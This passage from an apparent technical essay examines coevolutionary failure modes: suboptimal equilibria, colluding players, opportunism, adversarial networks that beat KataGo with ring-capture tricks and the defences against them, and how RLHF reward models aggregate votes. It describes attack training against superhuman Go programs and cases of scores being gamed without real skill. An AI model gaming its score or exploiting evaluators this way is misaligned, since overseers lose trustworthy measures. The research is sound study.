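The populations then move away from c with c. Once most column partners are c, row b earns 6 and row c only 5, so b takes over the row population. Against row b, column b earns 7 and column c earns 6, so b takes over the column population too. (In a small population, b may have died out by then, and a mutation would have to bring it back.) The run ends at b with b, where either population would lose by changing alone. The payoff would fall by 37 points if one side switched to a, although it would rise by 4 if both did.

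Part a can win only if it is already common. If b and c are equally frequent among the partners, row a has the highest average only when more than 61% of the column partners are a, and column a only when more than 65% of the row partners are a.

If we change only the aggregation rule, scoring each part by its payoff with its best partner instead of its average payoff, row a leads with 11, against 7 for b and 5 for c. Column a also leads with 11, against 7 for b and 6 for c.

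The wrong-target explanation predicts this result. The failure occurred even though we computed every average exactly, over all the partners. The new rule can't have helped by making the search easier, since all nine pairs were available from the start. No part exploited a fault in the scoring either, because c really does perform better on average with a random partner than a does.

### Two places to stop

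Wiegand reached a similar diagnosis a year before Ficici's thesis. He argued that cooperative algorithms do optimize, and that the open question was what they optimize. To answer it, he studied a model with two infinite populations in which every part meets every partner and reproduces in proportion to its average payoff.

He proved that a pair is stable in this model if its payoff is higher than every other payoff in its row and column. Populations that start close enough to such a pair will converge to it. In the climbing game, the cells with 11 and 7 meet this condition. The 6 fails because its row contains a 7, and the 5 fails because its column contains a 6. The game therefore has two stable pairs, and a larger game with n options for each part can have up to n.

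An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that evolves whole pairs doesn't have this problem under the same ideal conditions. The pair a with a scores highest of the nine in every generation, so its share grows faster than any other pair's. Splitting the pair into separately scored parts makes b with b a stable outcome.

Both stable pairs are Nash equilibria, and one of them is the solution the designer wanted. Unlike in the run that ended with C, the implemented concept therefore allows the right answer, but it also accepts a worse one. The starting mixture determines which one the populations reach. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* describes the same tendency in practice, where cooperative coevolutionary algorithms tend to move towards stable states whether or not those states are optimal.

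Wiegand tested what makes a worse equilibrium attractive with a function that has two peaks. Each population supplies a whole number from 1 to 8. A pair's payoff is the larger of

100 − s[(8 − x)² + (1 − y)²] and 75 − [(1 − x)² + (8 − y)²].

The taller peak is at x = 8, y = 1, and the lower one is at x = 1, y = 8. Raising s makes the taller peak narrower without making it lower. At s = 2 it covers 28 of the 64 pairs, and at s = 64 it covers three.

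With partners spread evenly over the eight values of y, x = 8 averages 68 when s is 2 but only 29.6 when s is 64, while x = 1 averages 57.5 in both cases. When Wiegand ran the model from thousands of random starting mixtures, the populations always ended at one of the two peaks, and narrowing the taller peak made them more likely to end at the lower one.

He then ran a real algorithm with two populations of 100, using peaks of 150 and 140. Each part's score was its average with all 100 members of the other population. He tried eight values of s, from 2 to 256, with 50 runs of 100,000 evaluations at each. As s rose and the taller peak narrowed, more runs settled on the lower one, and at s = 256 all 50 did. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with 200 whole solutions found significantly better results at every setting, and its failures did not rise as sharply.

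The comparison is reasonably fair because both algorithms had the same number of individuals and evaluations and used the same kind of selection and mutation. But the populations were finite, which also made a narrow peak harder to find. The failures in these runs may therefore come from both a wrong target and weak search, whereas the infinite-population model isolates the effect of the target.

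### Rewarding the best partnership

Since the average misleads the populations, Wiegand proposed mixing it with the best payoff that a part could achieve with any partner:

score = (1 − δ) × average + δ × best possible payoff.

At δ = 0 this is ordinary averaging. At δ = 1 the score no longer depends on the current population, so the algorithm is not really coevolutionary, and in the infinite model it converges to the best pair, provided that pair is unique. In the climbing game with an even mix of partners, a becomes the leading row part once δ exceeds 0.57 and the leading column part once δ exceeds 0.67.

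In Wiegand's model, the right value of δ depended on the problem. A reasonable range of values worked when the taller peak was broad, but δ was difficult to set when that peak was narrow.

A real program also has to estimate the best possible payoff, for example from partnerships it has already tried. If a poor estimate has too much influence early in the run, it can drive the populations into a bad region they can't escape. If the estimate has too little influence, or comes too late, the populations will settle on an equilibrium as before.

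In *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003) tried biased scoring in three problem domains and concluded that it can help coevolution find better results in some of them. The claim is modest, but it supports the diagnosis outside Wiegand's model. They developed the approach further in *Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (Panait, Luke and Wiegand, 2006), where they attribute these pathologies to the game-theoretic nature of the algorithms.

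In *On Identifying Global Optima in Cooperative Coevolution* (2005), Bucci and Pollack treated each partner as a separate test and compared parts by Pareto dominance, without combining the outcomes. In the climbing game, this keeps row a, because no other row part earns 11 with partner a. It also keeps b and c, because no single rival does at least as well as either of them with every partner. The program can then try all pairs of surviving parts and report a with a.

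This works only if a is present in the other population. If the column partners are all b or c, row a scores −30 and 0, row b scores 7 and 6, and row c scores 0 and 5. Both other rows dominate row a, so the Pareto rule discards it, as averaging would. As in COMPARE-ON-ONE, a better selection rule doesn't help when the necessary test is missing.

A third remedy helped even though it kept the average. Wiegand placed two populations on matching 7 × 7 grids and scored each part by its average result with the nine partners at and around the same position on the other grid. On a lopsided version of the two-peak problem, this worked far better than having no grid. He suggested that the grid kept the two populations changing at similar speeds, so that neither settled before the other.

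The grid may also have helped by changing the weights in the average. A part on a grid meets only nearby partners, so six a's in a neighbourhood of nine would be about enough for a to lead there, even if a were rare elsewhere. This would still fit the wrong-target account if the target includes how often a part meets each partner. Wiegand's experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from his own.

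### The best partner has to turn up

Best-partner scoring changes the target, but a program still has to find the partner with which each part does best. If it draws a few partners at random from an even mix of a, b and c and scores each row part by its best result, the expected scores are as follows.

| Partners drawn | Row a | Row b | Row c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 |
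| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.72 | 4.34 |
| All | 11 | 7 | 5 |

With one partner, the best result is also the average result, so the new rule changes nothing. With two, *a* only ties with *c*. With three or more, *a* leads, and the same is true in the column population.

These figures assume that a third of the partners are a. If only 10% are a and the rest are split evenly between b and c, row a needs ten partners to overtake b. A program that draws three partners will usually miss the valuable partnership and select against a, which makes it rarer still. The target is right here, and the failure comes from estimation.

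Sometimes no practical sample of partners is large enough. Wiegand analyzed a trap function on strings of 0s and 1s, in which each added 1 lowers the score unless it completes a string of all 1s, the best solution. He divided the string into at least four parts and gave each part its own population. An all-1s part scores well only if every other part is also all 1s, so selection fills the populations with 0s. Wiegand argued that better ways of choosing partners wouldn't help, because a population would have to grow exponentially with the length of the string to keep even one all-1s part.

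Noisy payoffs cause a different problem. Suppose c with c yields 20 or −10 with equal probability, instead of always 5. The average is still 5, so a with a is still the best pair. But with five partners drawn from an even mix, row c's best result now averages about 12, compared with 9.43 for row a. Drawing more partners widens the gap, because c's best result approaches 20 while a's can never exceed 11.

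The program can correct this by playing each pair several times and averaging the results before taking the best partner. After 25 matches, the average for c with c would usually be within 3 points of 5 and would seldom exceed 11. This takes 25 times as many matches, so a program limited to a fixed number of matches has to choose between trying more partners and measuring each partnership more accurately. Averaging repeated matches of a single pair is harmless here, unlike the original mistake of averaging over partners that the finished solution would never use.

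### When the designer wants robustness

Some designers want a part that works with many partners. Wiegand gives the example of a robot team in which a motor might fail and make one robot behave unexpectedly. The team might then do better on a broad, lower peak, where small changes reduce performance only slightly, than on a tall, narrow one. He suggests that cooperative algorithms may suit such problems better than they suit the search for an ideal pair.

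Whether this excuses the result in the climbing game depends on how often partners fail. Suppose that the row part works as intended, but the column partner fails with probability ε and then plays one of the other two options at random. The expected payoffs are

- a with a: 11 − 26ε
- b with b: 7 − 19ε
- c with c: 5 − 5ε.

At a failure rate of 10%, these come to 8.4, 5.1 and 4.5, so a with a is still the best of the three. The pair c with c becomes better only when the partner fails more than 29% of the time. The populations settle on b with b, which is not the best pair at any failure rate, whichever partner fails.

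Averaging over an even mix of partners amounts to assuming that the intended partner fails two thirds of the time. Once the populations have converged, averaging amounts to assuming that the intended partner never fails. A designer who wants robustness would have to choose a failure rate and build it into the score, because otherwise the assumed rate depends on how varied the population is.

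## Coevolving players that stop challenging each other

Opponents in a competitive coevolutionary algorithm are meant to expose each other's weaknesses. Sometimes they instead settle into a way of playing that gives both sides acceptable scores and exposes no weaknesses. Learning then stops, although both could still improve a great deal. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, call this a mediocre stable state and describe the players as colluding. This collusion needs no intention or communication, because each side's behaviour makes it worthwhile for the other to carry on as before.

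This failure looks more like gaming than any other in coevolution, because the players seem to have found a way to score well without playing well.

### A backgammon program that played itself

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network to play backgammon by having it play itself thousands of times. A later version, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. Self-play had a poor record in other games, so the success seemed due to his method, temporal-difference learning, which trains a network to predict the outcome of the game from each position. Pollack and Blair suspected that much of the success was due to backgammon itself, and they tested this with a far simpler method.

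Their network had 3,980 adjustable numbers, called weights, which all started at zero. It rated positions, and the program always chose the legal move that led to the highest-rated position. In each generation, the program made a challenger by adding small random changes to the champion's weights, had the two play a few games, and changed the champion if the challenger won enough of them.

At first, a winning challenger replaced the champion outright. The networks improved rapidly and then declined to mediocrity. Pollack and Blair attributed the decline to luck, though it resembles a mediocre stable state. This is an estimation failure, because a few games of backgammon can't reliably show which of two similar players is better. Lucky novices therefore kept replacing better champions.

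They made three changes. The two networks now played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. When a challenger won, the champion's weights moved only 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The number of wins required rose during the run, from 3 games out of 4 to 5 out of 6 and finally 7 out of 8. If the games were independent, a slightly inferior challenger with a 45% chance of winning each one would pass the first of these tests 24% of the time and the last less than 2%.

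After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program that Tesauro trained on human experts' preferences. Only one of ten further runs with the same timetable produced a competitive player. When the requirement instead rose only after challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time, all ten runs produced one.

Pollack and Blair also trained networks against fixed opponents taken from the first run. A network learned quickly against a weak opponent until it was winning most of its games, and learned very slowly at first against a strong one. Using the current champion as the opponent worked better than using any of these fixed opponents, apparently because it kept the chance of winning near 50%. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports a related effect in a contest between attackers and defenders, where one side's strategies quickly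 stopped developing once the other side stopped adapting.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, showed that Pollack and Blair were wrong to believe their players came close to his 1992 results. His 1992 network, which was the same size as theirs, won 56% of 10,000 games against PUBEVAL. He estimated the difference between it and their players at 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best network won 41%. Its weights were still so small that it could do little more than add up separate features of the board. He suggested that their simpler method had failed to find the more complex solutions that the network could represent. If so, the players stopped improving because the search was weak, not because they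 colluded.

### A teacher with a reason to ask easy questions

Simple self-play had still worked surprisingly well in backgammon, though it so often fails elsewhere. To explain the difference, Pollack and Blair described learning as a game between a teacher, who asks questions, and a student, who answers them. In self-play, each player has both roles, because every move sets the opponent a problem. The student wants to avoid correction, and whether the teacher looks for the student's weaknesses depends on what it gains by finding them.

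Suppose the teacher can set ten easy questions or ten hard ones, and the student can prepare or coast. The student gets every easy question right either way. On the hard ones, a prepared student gets eight right and a coasting student gets none. The student loses one point for preparing.

| | Student's payoff, easy questions | Student's payoff, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Student coasts | 10 | 0 |
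| Student prepares | 9 | 7 |

If the teacher's reward is the number of right answers, easy questions always bring at least as much reward as hard ones. If a hard question might be answered wrong, easy questions bring more, whatever the student does. When the questions are easy, the student does best by coasting. Easy questions and coasting therefore form a Nash equilibrium, which gives both players their highest possible payoff.

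Rewarding the teacher for wrong answers ends this arrangement, because hard questions then always earn the teacher more reward and the student does better to prepare. But if preparation takes many small steps and the first few don't yet produce any right answers, the student has no reason to take them, and disengagement returns. Pollack and Blair argue more generally that questions may become too easy when the two rewards rise together and too difficult when they are opposed.

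Students who teach each other might avoid both problems, but players of similar ability can also do well by narrowing what they ask of each other.

### Why opponents would collude

Collusion is harder to explain in a game where one side gains exactly what the other loses. If neither player in such a game can gain by changing strategy, each player's strategy guarantees its equilibrium payoff against every possible opponent. In an evenly balanced game, that payoff is at least half the points on average. So if outsiders can regularly beat a player, its current opponent could do better by switching to some other strategy, and an unlimited search would find that strategy.

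Pollack and Blair call mediocre stable states Nash equilibria, meaning equilibria of the game between teacher and student. The payoffs in that game can differ from those of the game being learned, and the players have only a limited ability to change themselves.

In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack explain how coevolving players can keep their play narrow. A player that is better at style X than at style Y benefits from steering games towards X, and if most games are in style X, it benefits from improving at X. Coevolution can break this loop, because an opponent that becomes good at X gives the player a reason to steer away from it. But if both players steer towards X, each has more reason to specialize in it, and Y may disappear from their games.

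A mutant could then win by being better at Y and steering games there. It needs both traits, because skill at Y is useless if games never reach Y, and steering games there doesn't help a player that is no better at Y than its opponent. Both traits may take a long time to appear together in a small population, but an unlimited search would produce them. This kind of collusion is therefore a search failure by our first check.

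Players can also take turns throwing games by making bad early moves. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, each player averages 0.5, the same as two equal players who compete honestly. But if a win is worth 3, a draw 1 and a loss 0, as in football, two players who always draw earn 1 point each per game, while two who take turns winning average 1.5. If each stops throwing games as soon as the other does, a player who refuses to take part loses points over a long series. More searching won't remove this arrangement, because the scoring rule rewards it. Lowering only the value of a win from 3 to 2 would remove the advantage over drawing, so the second check points to a wrong target.

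Backgammon makes these arrangements difficult. It has no draws, and almost any position can eventually lead to any other, so players can't easily confine the game to one style. The dice also prevent players from reliably losing on purpose. Pollack and Blair had their final network play itself, then replayed positions from those games with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides could still block or hit each other's pieces, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%.

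Dice alone would not be enough to prevent collusion. In Monopoly, as Pollack and Blair point out, an early advantage keeps growing, whereas a backgammon player who is behind usually still has a chance to recover and can learn something from the next move. Their explanation that these features prevented collusion is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they measured how backgammon behaves without comparing it with a version that had less luck.

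### Friendly and hostile predictors

In 1998 Ficici and Pollack designed a game in which they could change the players' incentives directly. They evolved one population of generators, which produced strings of 0s and 1s, and two populations of predictors, which tried to guess them. The generators were rewarded for being predictable to the "friendly" predictors and unpredictable to the "hostile" ones.

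A simplified score shows why both kinds of predictor matter. A generator's score is the share of its digits that the friendly predictors guess correctly, plus the share that the hostile predictors get wrong. Predictors that haven't learned the pattern guess half the digits correctly.

| String | From friendly predictors | From hostile predictors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A pattern that neither can predict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
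| A pattern that only the friendly ones can predict | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A generator paired only with friendly predictors gets the maximum score by producing a string of 0s, so neither side gains from attempting anything harder. If it faces only hostile predictors, it scores best with a pattern far too hard for them to predict, and they disengage because they can only guess. With both kinds, it has to find a pattern that the friendly predictors can learn and the hostile ones haven't learned yet. Once the hostile predictors learn it, the total score falls back to 1 and the generator benefits from finding a new pattern.

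Even the combined game doesn't guarantee progress. Ficici and Pollack found that subtle changes to the rules determined whether the game was open-ended and whether an arms race developed. But later work supports mixing cooperation and competition. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which Moran and Pollack showed that the mix can lead to greater growth in complexity.

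The friendly-only game fits Ficici's later argument well. The generators and predictors do exactly what they are rewarded for, and anyone could work out from those rewards, before running the program, that a string of 0s would satisfy both.

### Telling collusion from gaming

The third check is whether the score tracked the goal until optimized candidates broke the link. This can happen with the teacher and the student. If half the questions are hard at first, a prepared student averages 8 and a coasting one 5, so the payoffs rank them correctly. Once selection has left only teachers who ask easy questions, the coasting student gets 10 and the prepared one 9, so the coasting student now ranks higher without having learned anything.

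That student is still coasting, however. Only the questions have changed, because of how the teachers were rewarded. The run that ended with C was a case of a wrong target for the same reason.

The student would be gaming the test if it caused the change. Pollack and Blair mention students who give their teacher good evaluations in return for not asking harder questions. If a teacher had been asking a fair mixture of questions and stopped because of the good evaluations, the student would have raised its marks by disabling the test, even though the teacher was also following an incentive.

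To tell the two apart, an experimenter could save some opponents from early in the run, when results against them still agreed with an outside measure of skill, and test later players against them. The saved opponents could respond during a match but would no longer evolve. A player that depends on easy tests would drop back to the score that matches its skill. If a player still scored far above that level, it would be using an exploit that also works on the saved opponents.

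If the trick needs a partner that has evolved to cooperate, as throwing alternate games does, the high score would also disappear against the saved opponents. Collusion can therefore look like gaming from the scores alone when the cause is a wrong target or a failed search. Telling these apart requires looking at the payoffs. The target is wrong if the payoffs make the arrangement profitable for both sides, as 3 points for a win does. The search is at fault if a better strategy could break the arrangement but the search hasn't found one.

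### Beating a better player with one trick

Players can also compete as hard as they can and still raise their scores without much general skill. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon call it opportunism when a trivial solution displaces a promising, sophisticated one by exploiting one specific weakness. They regard overspecialization as the mirror image, because a specialist can lose to a trivial player that poses a different problem. Both can come from intransitivity, since the trivial player may lose to others that the sophisticated one would beat.

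They studied a task devised by the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims, in which two simulated creatures compete for a cube placed between them. In Sims's method, each creature plays only the latest champion of the other population. Suppose an elaborate creature beats 60% of all opponents but loses to this champion, while a crude newcomer beats the champion but only 10% of the others. The newcomer scores 1 and the elaborate creature scores 0, so selection keeps the newcomer, although a designer who wants general ability would prefer the elaborate creature.

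Miconi and Channon proposed a different rule. In the simplest form of the rule, the program matches members of one population at random and removes any player that has lost N times. With N = 10, a player that loses 90% of its matches survives for about 11 matches on average, and one that loses 40% survives for 25. A trick that works on only one opponent therefore does little to help a player survive. The rule offers less protection against such tricks when most of the population shares the same weakness, because a player that exploits it will win most of its matches.

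If the newcomer gets the cube by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, the recorded win is correct and the measure has not been exploited. Competitive coevolution is meant to find such weaknesses. A win that depended on a fault in the simulated physics would be different, because the creature might not have got the cube under the intended rules.

The two overlap when the opponent is a proxy for something else. In Sims's method, the designer uses a creature's result against one champion as evidence of how it would do against many opponents. If such results usually ranked creatures correctly until the newcomer's trick made them unreliable, then beating the champion also exploited the measure. If the champion had never been a good guide to general ability, the score was the wrong target from the start. An experimenter could check by playing earlier creatures against a broad set of opponents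 and comparing that ranking with their results against the champion. The newcomer would be the right choice for a designer who only needed to beat that champion.

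## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Weak opponents can beat superhuman programs at the board game Go, much as the crude creature beats one champion. The best Go programs use neural networks that learn by self-play, as Tesauro's backgammon network did. Self-play resembles a coevolutionary algorithm with a single population because every opponent comes from the training run itself. However, it improves the network through small adjustments to its weights instead of mutation and selection.

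KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these estimates to explore continuations before each move. During training, the network learns to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who won. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to beat it without playing better Go.

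### Training an attacker

Researchers trained a second network against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves as if they were the program's own. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

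The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones were still inside its territory. Human players would normally treat such stones as dead and give KataGo the points, but the computer rules don't. This comes close to gaming, because the computer count usually matches the human one and the attacker found positions where they differ. However, KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and under those rules passing was a blunder.

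Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it, which is a legitimate win under any rules. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

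This second attacker took about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

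Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, so the three form a loop like rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues looked for such a loop because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would not have exposed a specific weakness. The loop also counts against an argument they cite, that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

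### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defense. In December 2022 they began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring of stones was forming, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

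For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its games played against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it combined information from small neighbourhoods of the board. It might therefore have learned a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and the program reached professional strength.

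| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
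| Nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was the only one that didn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. But this attacker had used less than 5% as much compute as the program it attacked, while the last attacker of the arms race had used 26%. During the defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

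In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. This reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. Recorded games are an easier test than an attacker trained against the new network, and every earlier defence failed that harder test. KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the commercial analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreads in complicated fights, but greater strength in ordinary games doesn't show that the networks can resist a new attacker. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups as one of the things Go programs still struggle with.

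### Weak search or the wrong opponents

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so the designer clearly wants a player that no opponent can beat on average when they take turns playing first. KataGo isn't that player, because the attacker wins 97% of games against it. An exact search for the best reply to KataGo would have exposed the weakness during training, and a tree search that followed every continuation to the end of the game would never lose the ring by mistake. By our first check, this is therefore a search failure. The attacker also wins less often when KataGo searches more, which fits that diagnosis.

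KataGo also falls short of perfect play when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) measures the gap by comparing the program with an exact solver on endgame puzzles.

The other diagnosis is that the training target is at fault. KataGo trained to beat copies of itself, and a copy has the same blind spots. If both sides judge a ring to be safe, neither tries to capture it, so neither loses a game because of the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only one such opponent discourages exploration. Suppose a ring would decide one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake could then raise KataGo's average score by at most 0.001 percentage points, even though the same mistake makes it lose almost every game against the attacker.

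"Beat the latest copy" is clearly a wrong target if taken literally. Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and got a player that loses to amateurs. A perfect player would presumably also beat KataGo almost every time, but this target gives no reason to prefer the perfect player to the one they got. Self-play avoids settling on a player like theirs because the opponent keeps changing.

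Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play, such as fictitious play, converge to a Nash equilibrium. But a program that always found the best reply only to its latest copy would cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors. Exact computation therefore doesn't guarantee unbeatable play, because the choice of opponents also matters.

Our second check changes only how much each opponent counts. The nine-round defence came close to this by giving attackers 18% of the games. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had met, but new attackers won with rings that look only slightly different to a human, which suggests that the mix of opponents wasn't the only problem. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network's learned representations don't generalize smoothly from one kind of ring to another.

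Ju and colleagues' results also suggest that self-play isn't the whole cause. They trained their full-size Go networks on a million human games, without self-play, and the 70% attack probability is for the convolutional one. Rings may be too rare in ordinary games, whether between humans or programs, for a network to learn to judge them. KataGo's weakness is therefore mainly a failure of search and coverage, though training only against copies of itself helps explain why the search missed it for so long.

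The balance may differ in other games. *GARIP* (2026) froze programs trained by plain self-play and trained a new opponent to exploit each one. In one game, the new opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 35% and then 28% as self-play continued, so more training made the program harder to exploit. In Connect Four, the win rate stayed at 79%. *GARIP* attributes the difference to cycling and reports that training against a running average of past versions helps in games where plain self-play cycles.

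### AlphaStar's league

The AI company DeepMind chose its opponents deliberately when it built AlphaStar, a program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains that self-play alone was not sufficient to produce strong players in a game this complex, where each player sees only part of the map. AlphaStar instead trained in a league with three kinds of player:

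- Main agents play against themselves and everyone else in the league. As *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) explains, they meet their toughest opponents more often.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and try to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against the whole league, including past versions, and look for weaknesses there.

Only the main agents matter in the end, so an exploiter can be a poor all-round player and still do its job, much as a parasite can be a useful test without winning every match. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that the exploiters periodically restart from a network trained on human games, which keeps the league varied. The league stores past players, like a hall of fame, but it also includes opponents trained specifically to expose the main agents' weaknesses.

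*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That ranking measures strength against people playing normally, and KataGo would have scored very well on a similar measure. The ranking doesn't show how AlphaStar would do against an attacker trained to beat its final version.

The league also took a lot of computation. It ran for 14 days with 16 specialized processors for each agent, and each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft. When another team rebuilt the league for *TStarBot-X* (2020), a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

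*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exploitability in a fighting game by freezing each trained player and training an attacker against it. Players trained in a league or with PSRO, a method rather like the Nash memory, were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. People could still beat the tested players fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. The comparison was with single-player training, so it doesn't show how much a league improves on plain self-play.

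### When no player is best

The league still aimed to produce one strong main agent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, asked what training should aim for when there may be no best player. They write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, with positive numbers for wins and negative ones for losses. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f such that

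φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a purely transitive game, players rank in the same order against every opponent, so beating a stronger copy of yourself each time is real progress. In a purely cyclic game, each player's results average zero over all opponents, so a gain against some means a loss against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play suits the transitive part, but in the cyclic part, they write, "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear."

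Their answer is to measure a whole population. Let populations P and Q play a game in which each side chooses one of its members to compete. If p and q are the equilibrium probabilities of those choices, then

performance of P against Q = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j), summed over all pairs of members.

Suppose Q has all three moves in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If P has only rock, its performance is −1, because Q can always answer with paper. With rock and paper, P does best to play paper two thirds of the time, and its performance rises to −1/3. With all three moves, it reaches 0. The population improves even though no single move does. Adding a member to P can never lower its performance.

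Balduzzi and colleagues want to find strategies that exploit weak opponents as well as reach the equilibrium. They developed a version of PSRO in which each player that the equilibrium uses trains against the opponents it already beats or ties with. Each of these players builds on its strengths and ignores its weaknesses, which makes the population more varied. That would be the wrong target for a designer who wants one Go player without a fatal weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the method could produce many narrow specialists if every player has its own trick that works only on particular opponents.

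Balduzzi and colleagues compared their method with self-play and two other forms of PSRO on two games with strong cycles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, players divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. Their method had the best population performance in both games and self-play had the worst. Part of that gap arose because self-play output only its final player, while the other methods output a population. When they kept every player that self-play had produced, that population slightly outperformed the two other forms of PSRO in Blotto but still came last in the second game.

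## Preference training that counts votes by an unchosen rule

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them on the results of contests between answers to a question. People pick the winners, whereas in Go the rules determine who won. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers have to score each answer by comparing it with others, and they need a rule to combine the comparisons. In the standard method, that rule comes from a statistical formula and is equivalent to an old voting rule, which nobody deliberately adopted.

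### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see a question with two answers and pick the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

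The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of answers a and b, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise.

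Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when raters disagree for reasons the reward model can't see, such as having different values or following different instructions. They called these reasons hidden context and proved that the fitted scores in this case rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

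At the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equality to 1929 work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

In coevolutionary terms, every answer is both a candidate and a test for the others. Borda count applies the maximum expected utility rule to the results, so it has the same weakness as an average over current opponents, which is that it depends on which opponents are present.

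### A majority's first choice comes second

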